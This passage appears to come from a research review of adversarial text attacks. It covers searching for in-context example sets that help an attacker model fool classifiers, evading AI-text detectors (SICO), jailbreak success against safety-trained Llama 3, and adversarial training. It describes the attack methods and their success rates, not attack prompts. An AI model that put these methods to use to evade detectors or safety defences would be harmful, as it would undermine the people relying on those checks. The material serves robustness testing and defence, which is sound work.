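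When Mehrabi and colleagues increased λ₂, the weight on variety in FLIRT's scoring rule, the prompts became more varied but fewer of them worked. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a similar reward for an attacker model that learns by training instead of from in-context examples. This reward slightly lowered success on the kinds of attack used in training and raised it on other kinds, but with some settings the training collapsed and almost no attacks worked.

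The writer can also use earlier attempts to avoid repeating itself. *SIRAJ* (2025) tests AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling other programs, and aims for test cases that lead to different sequences of calls. When the writer could see its earlier test cases, the average number of different sequences rose from 18.3 to 28.4.

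## Searching over whole sets of in-context examples

FLIRT's rules update a list of examples one entry at a time. An attacker could instead compare complete sets. The attacker would put each set in the attacker model's prompt, have the model rewrite a batch of texts, and count how many rewrites fool the source model. The attacker would then use the set with the highest count for all later texts.

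Most research on choosing sets of in-context examples concerns ordinary tasks such as classification or arithmetic, where the examples help a model answer correctly. This research is only indirect evidence about choosing examples for an attacker model, which need to help it write texts that cause another model to make mistakes.

### The selection problem

Suppose the example pool holds N pairs, each with an original sentence and a reworded version. The attacker picks k of these pairs and orders them to form an example set S. The attacker model then rewrites a new text x as A(x, S), with S in its prompt.

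To compare sets, the attacker needs development texts, which are labelled texts set aside for this purpose. For each source model f, only the texts that f classifies correctly count:

success of S on f = (texts whose rewrite A(x, S) passes the fidelity check and fools f) ÷ (texts that f classified correctly)

The search looks for the set of in-context examples, S, with the highest average attack success across all the source models. Counting a rewrite that fails the fidelity check as a failed attack, as Xu and colleagues did, keeps the search from favoring a set that leads the attacker model to reverse what a review says. This safeguard is only as reliable as the check, so people still have to read a sample of the rewrites produced with the chosen set.

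With a pool of 50 pairs and five examples per prompt, the number of possible sets is

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 2,118,760

Five examples can be arranged in 120 orders, so choosing them from a pool of 50 gives 254,251,200 possible prompts. Scoring one prompt on 100 development texts takes 100 rewrites, so scoring every prompt would take about 25 billion rewrites, or about 800 years at one per second. A realistic search can score a few hundred prompts, roughly one in a million.

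### Why the five best examples may not make the best set

One shortcut is to test each of the 50 pairs alone and put the five best in the prompt. This takes only 50 tests, but it assumes that an example's effect doesn't depend on the other examples in the prompt.

Two good examples can be redundant. Suppose that a pair showing irony leads the attacker model to fool a classifier on 40 of 100 film reviews. Another irony pair works on 38, nearly all of them the same reviews, and a pair showing technical jargon works on 25, mostly different ones. If the attacker model imitates whichever example suits the review, the two irony pairs together might work on 42 reviews, while the first irony pair and the jargon pair might work on 60. The shortcut would still pick the two irony pairs, because each works on more reviews than the jargon pair does.

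Examples can also do harm in combination, even when nothing is wrong with any of them. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, separate an example's correctness from its utility. An example is correct if its answer is right. Its utility is the difference it makes to the model's error rate:

utility of an example = (error rate without it) − (error rate with it)

If a model errs on 10% of texts when given all its in-context examples and on 7% when one is removed, that example's utility is −3 percentage points. This value depends on the other examples in the set and on the texts tested, so the same example might have a positive utility in another set.

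Qiu and colleagues gave language models 32 labelled sentences as examples for classifying film reviews, then replaced between a quarter and all of them with edited versions. An edit might change "I can say" to "I can't say", and they changed the label to match, so every example was still correct. They also specified in the prompt that the task was sentiment analysis. Accuracy on ordinary reviews still fell in every model family they tried, and in some cases the models did worse than with no examples. They tested each condition with 100 random choices of which sentences to replace, so one unlucky choice can't explain the result.

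Similar edits also reduced performance on logic puzzles and arithmetic problems. Here the researchers added irrelevant facts, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there are, without changing the answers. The drop was largest for smaller models, harder tasks and prompts with a larger share of edited examples. Qiu and colleagues explain it as a shift in what the model infers from the prompt as a whole. For instance, after many examples that depend on a negation, the model may come to expect negation and misread reviews that contain none.

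This evidence is indirect because these models were classifying texts, not rewriting them. But the same thing could easily happen to an attacker model. Given five faithful rewordings that each add a double negative, it may add negations to every review, including those where a negation reverses the verdict.

A 2022 study by Yao Lu and others, cited by Qiu and colleagues, showed that reordering the same examples can also substantially change a model's predictions. *Prompt Optimization with EASE* (2024) describes this effect as repeatedly confirmed, and criticises earlier selection methods for putting the chosen examples in a random order. If a search tries each set in only one order, a good set might lose because its examples were in a bad order.

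### Search methods and their costs

The simplest method draws sets at random, scores them and keeps the best. The chance that 100 random draws include at least one of the best 1% of all sets is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and for the best 5% it is over 99%. These probabilities don't depend on how the examples interact. Any more complex search should have to beat random sampling with the same number of rewrites.

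Greedy addition builds a set one example at a time. It tests all 50 examples alone and keeps the best, then tests each of the other 49 beside it, and so on until the set has five. That takes 50 + 49 + 48 + 47 + 46 = 240 tests. It avoids the redundant second irony pair, since adding that pair would raise the score by only two points. But it can't find two examples that work only in combination, because neither scores well enough without the other to be added first. It also never removes an early choice that later additions have made useless. If the search also tries each new example in every position, the number of tests rises to 710.

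A beam search reduces the risk of a bad early choice by keeping several partial sets at each step. Gao, Sinha and Das (2025) built one for ordinary tasks that chooses the number of examples, their composition and their order together. A search that keeps three partial sequences at each step takes up to 50 + 3 × (49 + 48 + 47 + 46) = 620 tests to choose five examples from a pool of 50.

Swapping starts from a complete set and replaces one example at a time, keeping each replacement that raises the score. For a set of five with 45 unused examples, trying every single replacement takes 5 × 45 = 225 tests. The search gets stuck when the score can only be raised by replacing two examples at once, and checking every double replacement would take another 9,900 tests.

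Evolutionary search keeps a population of example sets. In each generation, it discards the weakest sets, combines parts of the strongest into new ones and randomly replaces a few examples. Two examples that work well together can therefore stay together in a new set. Running 20 sets for 15 generations would take 300 tests. *IclForge* uses an evolutionary search that accounts for dependence between examples, though it decides which unlabelled samples are worth paying someone to label. It reports accuracy 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points above standard methods with half as many labels, but this evidence is again indirect.

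The table compares the costs when each test uses 100 development texts. Every rewrite also needs a query to each source model.

| Method (pool of 50, sets of five) | Sets tested | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Five best single examples | 50 | 5,000 |
| Random sampling, 100 draws | 100 | 10,000 |
| Swapping, one full round | 225 | 22,500 |
| Greedy addition | 240 | 24,000 |
| Evolutionary search, 15 generations of 20 | 300 | 30,000 |
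| Beam search, keeping three | 620 | 62,000 |
| Greedy addition, every position | 710 | 71,000 |

A search can also edit the examples instead of choosing among them. In *Prompt Optimization via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Do, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had a language model write five variants of one example, tried each in the full prompt, kept the best if it was an improvement, and moved on to the next example. "Adversarial" in the title refers to a contest between a model that writes answers and another that tries to tell them from real ones, not to adversarial text. Together with similar edits to the instruction, this raised ChatGPT's score on a broad test of knowledge from 71.0% to 74.0%. Showing the editing model the prompts that had already done well, as a recycling loop does, made the results worse.

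### CASE: learning from every test

Testing one set of examples also gives information about other sets that share some of those examples. The methods above, as described, don't use this information. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2025) uses it to reduce the number of tests. The paper treats the search as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler must decide which of many machines to play next without knowing their payout rates. Here each possible set is a machine, and playing it means running the language model on a batch of validation texts, which serve the same purpose as development texts.

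Their method, CASE, predicts a set's score with a sum:

predicted score = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₖsₖ

For each example in the set, s is its average similarity in meaning to the validation texts, and α is a weight that CASE learns from the tests. With a pool of 50, CASE learns only 50 weights instead of two million separate scores. Each example belongs to 211,876 different sets of five, so a better estimate of its weight improves the prediction for all of them.

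CASE keeps a shortlist of the sets that currently look best and another of challengers. In each round it does the following:

1. It draws new sets at random, predicts their scores and adds the most promising to the challengers.
2. It finds the current favourite and the challenger whose ranking is most in doubt.
3. It tests one set from the two lists, choosing the one that should do most to settle that doubt.
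4. It updates the weights.

The search stops when no challenger could plausibly beat a favourite by more than a small margin. Purohit and colleagues report that CASE needed 87% fewer calls to the language model than the leading earlier methods and ran up to seven times faster, with no loss of accuracy. If the same saving applied to the 24,000 rewrites that a greedy addition needs, about 3,100 would be enough. But CASE was tested on ordinary tasks and compared with other elaborate methods.

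CASE adds up a fixed contribution from each example, which makes it efficient but prevents it from representing how examples interact. For instance, it can't represent an irony pair that adds little alongside another irony pair but a lot alongside a jargon pair. It also can't account for the order of examples. CASE runs the language model on complete sets, so a bad combination will score badly when tested, but CASE can only respond by lowering the weights of the examples involved. Similarity may also be a poor guide to choosing examples for attacks. A labelled review helps to classify similar reviews, whereas an adversarial pair may be useful because of the kind of edit it shows, whatever film it is about.

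### One set for every text, or a new set for each

With a fixed set of examples, the attacker searches once and uses the same set for every text. If the search takes 24,000 rewrites and the attacker then uses the chosen set on 10,000 texts, the search adds an average of 2.4 rewrites per text. Purohit and colleagues point out that the attacker model can also process the fixed part of the prompt once and reuse the result, which saves computation.

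The alternative is to retrieve examples for each text, usually those most similar to it. For a review that complains about a slow comedy, this would retrieve rewordings of other complaints about slow comedies. Retrieval needs no queries to a source model, and more similar examples may help the attacker model stay on the subject. In Bigdeli and colleagues' experiments with misleading medical articles, GPT-4o kept to the intended position more often when the examples came from the same question. But retrieval by similarity selects five examples that nobody has tested together, and similar examples are likely to be redundant.

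Running a full search for each text would defeat the purpose, because testing 240 sets on one review produces 240 rewrites, and the attacker would keep one that works. The high success rate would then come from having 240 tries.

CASE combines the two approaches. It finds several good sets in advance, then builds the prompt for each new text from those sets, selecting for similarity or variety. An attacker could use this to have one set for short ironic reviews and another for long earnest ones.

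A fixed set of examples has to work on texts that the search did not use. Wang and colleagues faced the same problem with their attack, which corrupts the examples in a classifier's prompt. Their original method tuned the corrupted examples to a single input, which limited their use on others. Their revised version works through a randomly chosen group of inputs in shuffled order, so the examples have to succeed on all of them. This is only an analogy for an attacker's prompt, because the corrupted examples mislead the model that reads them, but it is a good reason to score each set on many texts.

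### Why the winning set looks better than it is

Suppose 100 sets are all equally good, and each truly succeeds on half of all texts. If an attacker tests each on 100 texts, the scores will still differ by chance. Their standard deviation is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring set will appear to succeed about 62% of the time, although it is no better than the others. On new texts, its success rate will fall to around 50%.

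The same illusion can make the order of the examples look important. If an attacker tries all 120 orders of one set on 100 texts each, the best order will seem to reach about 63% even if order has no effect.

These figures assume that each test is an independent draw. If all the sets are tested on the same texts, and some texts are easy for every set and others hard, the scores differ less by chance and the error is smaller. Testing on more texts also reduces the error. With 400 texts per set, the set that appears best would score about 56%.

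Searching can still be useful. Suppose the sets' true success rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the variation from chance. The best of 100 sets would then score about 68% in the search and have a true rate of about 59%, so half of its lead over the average would be real. But the search scores alone aren't enough to tell whether its true rate is 50% or 59%.

To correct for selection error, the researcher should retest the winning set on texts that weren't used in the search and don't resemble the pairs in the pool. With 400 new texts, the margin of error is about 5 points. The researcher should also test several randomly drawn sets on the same texts to measure how much better the winner does than an ordinary set. If the researcher resumes the search after a disappointing result, testing the new winner on the same 400 texts would reintroduce selection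 error.

A search can also fit the quirks of its source models. If a set of examples scores well because one classifier is too sensitive to the word "simply", it will keep scoring well on new reviews judged by that classifier. To measure transfer, the researcher has to leave the target model out of the search. After hundreds of tests, the winning set may also be one whose rewrites exploit a weakness in the fidelity checker, so the final test should use a different checker or, preferably, people.

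### Scoring on several source models

Averaging a set's success rate over several source models should favour sets that transfer. Suppose one set fools three source models 80%, 20% and 20% of the time, and a second set fools them 50%, 45% and 55% of the time. A search on the first model alone would choose the first set. A search on all three would choose the second, because its average is 50% and the first set's is 40%. The second set seems to depend less on any one model's quirks, so it should have a better chance of fooling a fourth model.

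This prediction could fail if the source models share weaknesses that the target lacks, as three classifiers trained on the same reviews might. Ranking sets by their average rate can also favor a set that works well against only one model. For example, a set with rates of 95%, 45% and 45% would beat one with 60% on all three. Ranking sets by their lowest rate would avoid that. The choice of source models may matter as much as their number. According to Gu and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues searched for the group of source models whose adversarial texts transferred best.

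*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which swaps single words, gives the idea some support. Its test on BERT used four other classifiers as sources. For each possible edit, the attack adds up how strongly the four favor the correct label, with weights that differ between runs so that the resulting texts vary. It then ranks the finished texts by how well slightly altered versions still work, since a text that only just fools the sources may not fool other models. It tries the ten best on the target and succeeds if any of them fools it.

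The table gives success rates against BERT for SEP-Attack and two earlier attacks, which also used several source models and had ten tries.

| Texts | SEP-Attack | HAWR | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 70.2% | 38.0% | 19.1% |
| News summaries | 58.8% | 22.4% | 12.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.0% | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| IMDb film reviews | 99.1% | 25.9% | 37.4% |

Against GPT-3.5, SEP-Attack succeeded on 64.4% of Yelp reviews and 32.3% of news summaries, even though its source models were much smaller and older in design. So texts tuned on a group of models can transfer well. But all three attacks in the table used a group, and their results differ widely, so using several source models is not enough to ensure good transfer. Liu and colleagues didn't run SEP-Attack with a single source model, which would have tested the prediction. The final ranking step probably adds little, since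 leaving it out lowered the success rate on news summaries by only 0.4 points. The paper shows a larger drop for Yelp, from 99.1% to 92.7%, but its main results give 93.0% for Yelp and 99.1% for IMDb.

### SICO: optimising the examples for an attack

*Large Language Models can be Guided to Evade AI-Generated Text Detection* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing the whole problem. Its method, SICO, builds a prompt that has GPT-3.5 reword machine-written text so that detectors classify it as human-written. The correct label is still "machine-written" after rewording, so SICO can't succeed by changing the correct label. The rewording can still make the text unfit for its purpose.

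SICO starts with eight examples and edits them over six rounds, rather than choosing examples from a pool. In each round, it replaces words or rephrases sentences in all eight, keeping their order fixed and preferring versions that a source detector rates as more human. It then puts the eight new versions into the prompt together, has GPT-3.5 write 32 texts, and keeps the new set only if the average rating improves. Preparing a prompt cost about one dollar. Because SICO accepts or rejects the changes to all eight examples together, the result can't show which of them helped.

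Lu and colleagues measured the detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human-written one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate human-written texts as more machine-like than machine-written ones. The table shows the effect of the examples when GPT-3.5 reworded academic prose. The source detector guided the search, and the average covers that detector and two others.

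| Prompt for rewording | Source detector | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| No rewording | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Human-written texts as examples | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Instructions, no examples | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Instructions, examples before the search | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Instructions, examples after the search | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Before the search, including the eight examples was no more effective than leaving them out. After the search, they halved the detectors' average AUC. Using real human writing as the examples made detection slightly easier. Lu and colleagues suspect that human texts vary too much for GPT-3.5 to pick up what they have in common. This fits Qiu and colleagues' distinction between correctness and utility, since the human texts were correct examples but had no utility.

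The table compares the finished examples only with their own starting versions. It should also compare them with the best of several unedited sets tested on the same 32 inputs. Without that baseline, we can't say how much of the gain from six rounds of editing we could have achieved by simply choosing among unedited sets.

The search used only one of the six detectors in the main test. Lu and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the same texts with a plain instruction, a control that the other transfer studies lacked. The table gives AUC scores, including an average for the five detectors not used in the search.

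| Task | Detectors | Original | Plain paraphrase | SICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic prose | Source | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| | Five others | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Answers to questions | Source | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| | Five others | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Business reviews | Source | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| | Five others | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

Plain paraphrasing accounts for about a quarter to a third of the drop in the other detectors' performance, and SICO's prompt accounts for the rest. The other detectors did about as badly as the source detector, so searching against one detector was enough for good transfer in this case, perhaps because the detectors all rely on similar traces of machine writing.

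The choice of source detector still made a difference. On academic prose, the five detectors not used in the search had an average AUC of 0.41 when the search was guided by GPTZero, a commercial detector, 0.31 with DetectGPT, a statistical detector, and 0.28 with the original source. Lu and colleagues didn't combine the three sources, so their results don't test the prediction about several sources either.

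Three people rated SICO's rewordings for readability and for whether they did what the task required. The rewordings were nearly as readable as human writing, scoring 3.68 out of 5 against 3.92 for academic prose, with smaller gaps for the other kinds of text. The raters judged that 82.0% of SICO's academic texts did what the task required, compared with 98.2% of the human ones. For reviews, the figures were 72.4% and 73.8%, and all the answers to questions passed. Some of SICO's success on academic prose may therefore have involved a loss of content.

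GPT-3.5 and the six detectors all date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about today's systems. The comparison between examples before and after the search is more likely to still hold, because it used the same models for both.

### REACT: one chosen pair against random pairs

In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) chose examples from a pool and compared this with random sampling. Their system, REACT, trains a detector of machine-written text against an attacker model that keeps rewording texts to get past it. The pool starts with the training texts and grows with each rewording. A small stand-in model scores every text in the pool, and the attacker's prompt shows the one scored most human as a style to imitate and the one scored most machine-like as a style to avoid. This pair changes only as the pool grows and the stand-in model learns, regardless of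 which text is being reworded.

The comparison used prompts containing either this pair or one to five sampled pairs of human and machine texts. Duan and colleagues report that detectors trained with the single chosen pair were more accurate and harder to fool than those trained with any number of sampled pairs. Results with sampled pairs were also erratic. With four sampled pairs, attacks on one of the detectors succeeded about 20% of the time when it was trained on 128 texts, and nearly 70% when it was trained on 64.

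This suggests that two carefully chosen texts can work better than a longer random list. But the experiment measured the trained detector, not how often the attacker's rewordings succeeded, and a prompt that helps train a detector may not help the attacker evade one. REACT also chooses each text by its individual score and never tests how the two work together. The sampled pairs contained real human writing, whereas the most "human" text in REACT's pool could be one of the attacker model's own successful rewordings. Since human texts were poor examples in SICO's tests too, the chosen pair may have done better partly because of what the pool contained.

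## What the examples are worth for testing and training

Better in-context examples can make an attack succeed more often, but the usefulness of the extra successes depends on whether a developer wants them for testing or training. A test should measure how often someone could make the classifier fail, while training should make the next version fail less often, even under attacks that nobody has tried yet.

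### A success rate is a lower limit

Suppose that 60 of 100 film reviews each have some faithful rewording that a classifier gets wrong. One attack might find such a rewording for 35 of them and a better attack for 50, but no attack can find one for more than 60. If the reworded texts keep their labels, the measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on how often a model can be made to fail. A low rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak.

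In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) ran five jailbreak attacks on the same models, trying to get a harmful answer to each of 100 requests. One model was a version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called circuit breakers, which trains a model to turn harmful internal states into refusals. On this model, a gradient attack succeeded on 3% of the requests, and an attack that tries many random variations succeeded on 56%. In another attack, Inpainting, a language model starts from a harmful answer and fills in a request that could lead to it. This succeeded on 92% of the requests, so testing with only the gradient attack would have made the model look almost safe.

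For 94% of the requests, at least one of the five attacks worked. A tester should count a request as a failure if any attack works on it, because this gives a lower bound that new attacks can raise but not reduce. For the same reason, a tester may learn more from two example sets that fool a classifier on different reviews than from the best set alone.

### How the search budget changes the answer

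A strong attack that stops too early also makes a model look robust. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* shows this with a retriever, a model that finds the passages most relevant to a search query. The attack edited an irrelevant passage by adding typos and deleting, repeating or swapping words until the passage ranked first.

The researchers attacked an ordinary retriever and one they had trained on texts with such edits. The smaller search allowed up to 128 steps with 64 candidate texts per step, or about 8,000 in total. The larger one allowed up to 512 steps with 256 candidates per step, or about 131,000 in total.

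| Retriever | Success of the smaller search | Success of the larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Adversarial training | 9.28% | 78.01% |

An attack's success rate means little without the size of the search used. Adversarial training prevented 87% of the successful attacks when measured with the smaller search, but 22% when measured with the larger one. It raised the average number of steps from 63 to 263, counting each failure as 512, so the attack became much slower but remained possible. This is real protection against a spammer who gets 50 tries a day, but much less against someone who can run the model at home.

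Examples from long searches also need closer label checking, because an attack with no limit on its edits could eventually produce a relevant passage. In one of the study's examples, a different attack swapped words in a passage about trees until the passage ranked first for a question about caffeine. After 113 swaps, it mentioned coffee twice but was still mostly nonsense and didn't answer the question.

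### Why stored test sets age

Attacking every new model afresh takes a lot of computation, so researchers often store adversarial texts and reuse them. But the stored texts are ones that fooled a particular model, and many of them can fail against even a retrained copy of it. In *CAT-Gen* (2020), researchers gave texts that had fooled a convolutional network to a retrained copy. The copy correctly classified 84.7% of the texts from TextFooler and 82.9% of those from the older genetic attack. It correctly classified only 49.3% of the texts from CAT-Gen's own method, which uses a generative model to rewrite reviews more freely.

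A change in model design usually makes the examples lose more of their effectiveness, as the low transfer of BERT-Attack's texts showed. AdvGLUE has probably lost effectiveness more slowly because it includes only texts that also fooled two related models.

A falling failure rate on a stored set doesn't show that models have become harder to fool, because fresh attacks may still succeed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness* also attacked three sizes of a reward model, which scores a chatbot's replies during training, and found the largest hardly more robust than the smallest. Typos and word shuffles succeeded 86.0% of the time against the version with 1 billion parameters, 57.3% against the 3-billion version and 84.0% against the 8-billion version.

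Stored sets also make comparisons between models unfair. They contain only texts that the source model fails on, so almost any other model will look more robust. Once a set is public, its texts can end up in the training data of later models.

A tester could instead store the attacker's prompt and use it to write new texts for each model. This avoids relying on old texts, but prompts can also become less effective over time. In the 2025 re-test, PromptAttack's prompt rarely fooled GPT-4o, while attacks that revised their texts still worked. Old texts can still reveal a weakness in a new model, but a model that passes them needs to be tested with a fresh attack.

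### Retraining against the same attack

Adversarial training originally meant attacking a model throughout its training. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L for the loss and δ for a permitted change to the input x. The attack searches for the change that most increases the loss, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. This is slow even for images, where gradients guide the attack. Training on a collection of small photographs took Zheng and colleagues 2,027 minutes instead of 55.

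A search attack on text can need hundreds of queries per example, so most of the text studies here used a method that takes less computation. They attacked a trained model, added the successful texts to its training data with their correct labels, retrained it and repeated the attack.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 adversarial film reviews from their attack, *LimeAttack*, to retrain a model. The attack needs only the target model's output labels. It hides random words in a text and fits a simple linear model to the resulting labels to estimate which words matter. Liu and colleagues retrained BERT on texts from their beam-search attack, and Li and colleagues retrained a version of LLaMA on texts from TF-Attack.

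The last column of the table is the share of all texts that the model still classifies correctly under attack. It follows from the other two columns if each study used the standard definition of the success rate.

| Attack and texts | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack, short film reviews | 80.27 → 81.53% | 38.18 → 35.09% | 50 → 53% |
| Beam search, news summaries | 95.0 → 94.8% | 85.7 → 66.1% | 14 → 32% |
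| Beam search, entailment (MNLI) | 84.3 → 84.0% | 98.3 → 80.8% | 1 → 16% |
| TF-Attack, Yelp reviews | 97.4 → 95.9% | 81.3 → 65.7% | 18 → 33% |
| TF-Attack, IMDb reviews | 97.2 → 95.5% | 86.1 → 70.2% | 14 → 28% |
| TF-Attack, short film reviews | 95.9 → 91.7% | 83.2 → 71.8% | 16 → 26% |
| TF-Attack, news | 95.3 → 85.1% | 77.1 → 75.3% | 22 → 21% |

LimeAttack's three-point drop may be due to chance, since with about 800 reviews in each test, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly five points. The 1,000 new reviews were a modest addition to a training set of about 9,000, and the attack needed only about 25 queries per review afterwards instead of 22.

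The larger drops in the other rows are probably real, but the attacks still succeeded on most texts. On news, training on TF-Attack's texts lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points and left the model slightly more vulnerable to attack than before. Li and colleagues write that accuracy barely changed on any of their collections, which is hard to reconcile with the ten-point drop.

Repeating the attack throughout training can also make a model less accurate on ordinary text. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), researchers generated new adversarial texts on every pass through the training data. The attack's success rate fell gradually, but so did accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews.

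### Attacks that the training left out

All of these experiments trained and tested against the same attack, so the model may have learned only that attack's patterns. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) checked for this by training BERT on a few kinds of altered spam message and holding back the others. On unseen edits related to those in training, such as odd spacing or substituted characters, the model came within 2.3 points of one trained on every kind. The protection didn't extend reliably to changes in how a computer encodes the text, such as invisible characters or letters from other alphabets that look the same.

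*Unifying Adversarial Robustness* made a wider comparison. The table gives its results for rerankers, which sort the passages a retriever has found. The first three columns of numbers show the average number of steps an attack needed, counting failures as 512, so higher is better. Sentence injection inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the passage's score rises. The last column is a standard measure of search quality on ordinary text.

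| Trained on | Typos and shuffles | HotFlip swaps | Swaps suggested by a language model | Injection success | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Typos and shuffles | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| HotFlip swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| Small changes to word vectors | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 62.2 |
| Injected text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% | 61.9 |
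| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% | 62.3 |
| All except paraphrases | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% | 62.4 |

Training the reranker against one kind of small edit also helped against the others, but did little or nothing against injection. Training it on injected text nearly eliminated successful injections but made it slightly easier to attack with edits. Combining the two kinds of training helped defend against both attacks without reducing search quality.

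The pattern varied with the model's task. For reward models, training on injected text also raised the number of steps that typo and shuffle attacks needed from 98 to 163. Combined training raised that number to 276, although average accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.9%. For retrievers, it raised search quality from 57.0 to 57.7, but HotFlip swaps still succeeded every time, though they needed slightly more steps (24 instead of 16).

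The researchers then used the reward models to train chatbots. This tests the reward models against a new source of adversarial text, because a chatbot learns to produce whatever earns a high score, including replies that exploit the reward model's mistakes. A language model judged the chatbots in pairs. It preferred the one trained with the more robust reward model in 46% of comparisons and the other in 40% to 43%, depending on the training settings. The advantage is small but statistically significant.

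### Training on text that language models write

The experiment provides little evidence about adversarial rewrites, although paraphrases look like a poor choice in that table. Gemma 3 wrote the paraphrases with instructions to keep the content, tone and style, and nobody selected the ones that fooled a model. The reranker was then trained to give each paraphrase the same score as its original. None of the test attacks paraphrased whole passages, so the method wasn't tested against the kind of attack it most resembles.

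Still, *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) gives a reason to train on rewritten text. The researchers trained a detector with both small changes to the numbers that represent a text and paraphrases by a language model. They added the paraphrases because they considered the numerical changes a very crude substitute for real rewording.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) reports that adding adversarial texts to the training data (4,000 for a collection of short film reviews and 8,000 for IMDb) raised accuracy on other texts from the same generator from 0 to over 90%. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed stable. The starting figure is zero because the test contained only texts that had fooled the classifier. The classifier may also have learned to recognise this generator's style, which wouldn't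 help against adversarial text from other sources.

REACT, the system by Duan and colleagues, gives better evidence because it was tested against four strong attacks. The attacks succeeded 10.04% of the time on average, 3.66 percentage points less than against the best earlier detectors. Ordinary accuracy also rose, mainly when training data were scarce. In one collection, REACT reached 99.5% with 32 training texts, compared with 86.1% for an ordinary detector, but with 64 texts the gap was only 0.4 points. REACT also changed the training objective to control how close a text and its rewrite lie in the detector's internal representation, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the rewrites.

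Hu and colleagues separated the contributions more clearly. They argue that adversarial training usually covers small changes around a fixed list of requests and misses natural variations, such as the same request in the past tense. Their method fills the gap as follows:

1. A diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, receives a harmful answer and writes 1,000 requests that might lead to it.
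2. The researchers try these on the model they want to protect and keep the 16 that work best, giving 1,600 requests for 100 kinds of harmful behaviour.
3. Training makes small worst-case changes to the word vectors of these requests and teaches the model to refuse them.

The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless requests that sound dangerous.

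| Training | Gradient attack | Attacker model revising its prompts | Random variations | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Vector changes only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Generated requests only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Both | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

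The combination cut the share of requests on which any attack worked from 88% to 36%, but almost all of that gain came from Inpainting, whose requests are written in the same way as the training data. On the gradient attack and the attacker model, the combined method and vector changes alone differ by five points or less, which could be chance with 100 requests. The benefit outside Inpainting was clearer on a second model, Qwen 2.5 14B, where the attacker model's success rate fell from 14% to zero.

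Vector changes alone reduced the share of harmless requests that Llama 3 answered from about two thirds to less than half. Adding the generated requests didn't make it refuse more of them. A developer would have to decide whether the extra safety is worth that many needless refusals.

Variety also helped. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of different requests per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16, Inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%. An attacker model that keeps producing near-copies of one successful text would therefore probably supply much poorer training data than its success rate suggests.

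### Do transferable examples train better models?

Li and colleagues write that training on adversarial examples improves robustness more when the examples transfer better. They cite Zheng and colleagues, whose work covered only images and a special kind of transfer.

Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial images made for versions of a model from the previous three passes through the training data fooled the current model more reliably than images made for separately trained models did. They therefore kept each altered image and continued the attack from it on the next pass, instead of starting again from the original. This strengthened the attack with little extra computation. Training was 12 to 14 times faster at similar robustness, and accuracy under attack improved by up to 7.2%.

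Transfer mattered here because it let one attack build on another. The experiment didn't compare examples that transfer well between separate models with those that transfer badly. Its results also fit the evidence on stored test sets, since alterations made early in training soon became less effective as the weights changed. Zheng and colleagues had to discard them periodically and start again from the original images.

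The claim is still plausible for text. A retrained model learns little from a text it would have classified correctly anyway, and the copy in the CAT-Gen study already got most of TextFooler's texts right. Texts that fool many models are more likely to show a weakness that the next version will share. But if a text transfers only because its true label has changed, training on it with the old label would teach the classifier a mistake.

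CAT-Gen's results partly support the claim. Its texts fooled the retrained copy more often than TextFooler's did, and training on them gave the best protection against CAT-Gen while keeping accuracy high on the other attacks. But training on a method's texts tends to protect best against that same method, and accuracy on the other attacks was already above 80%. CAT-Gen's texts also differ from word swaps in ways other than how well they transfer.

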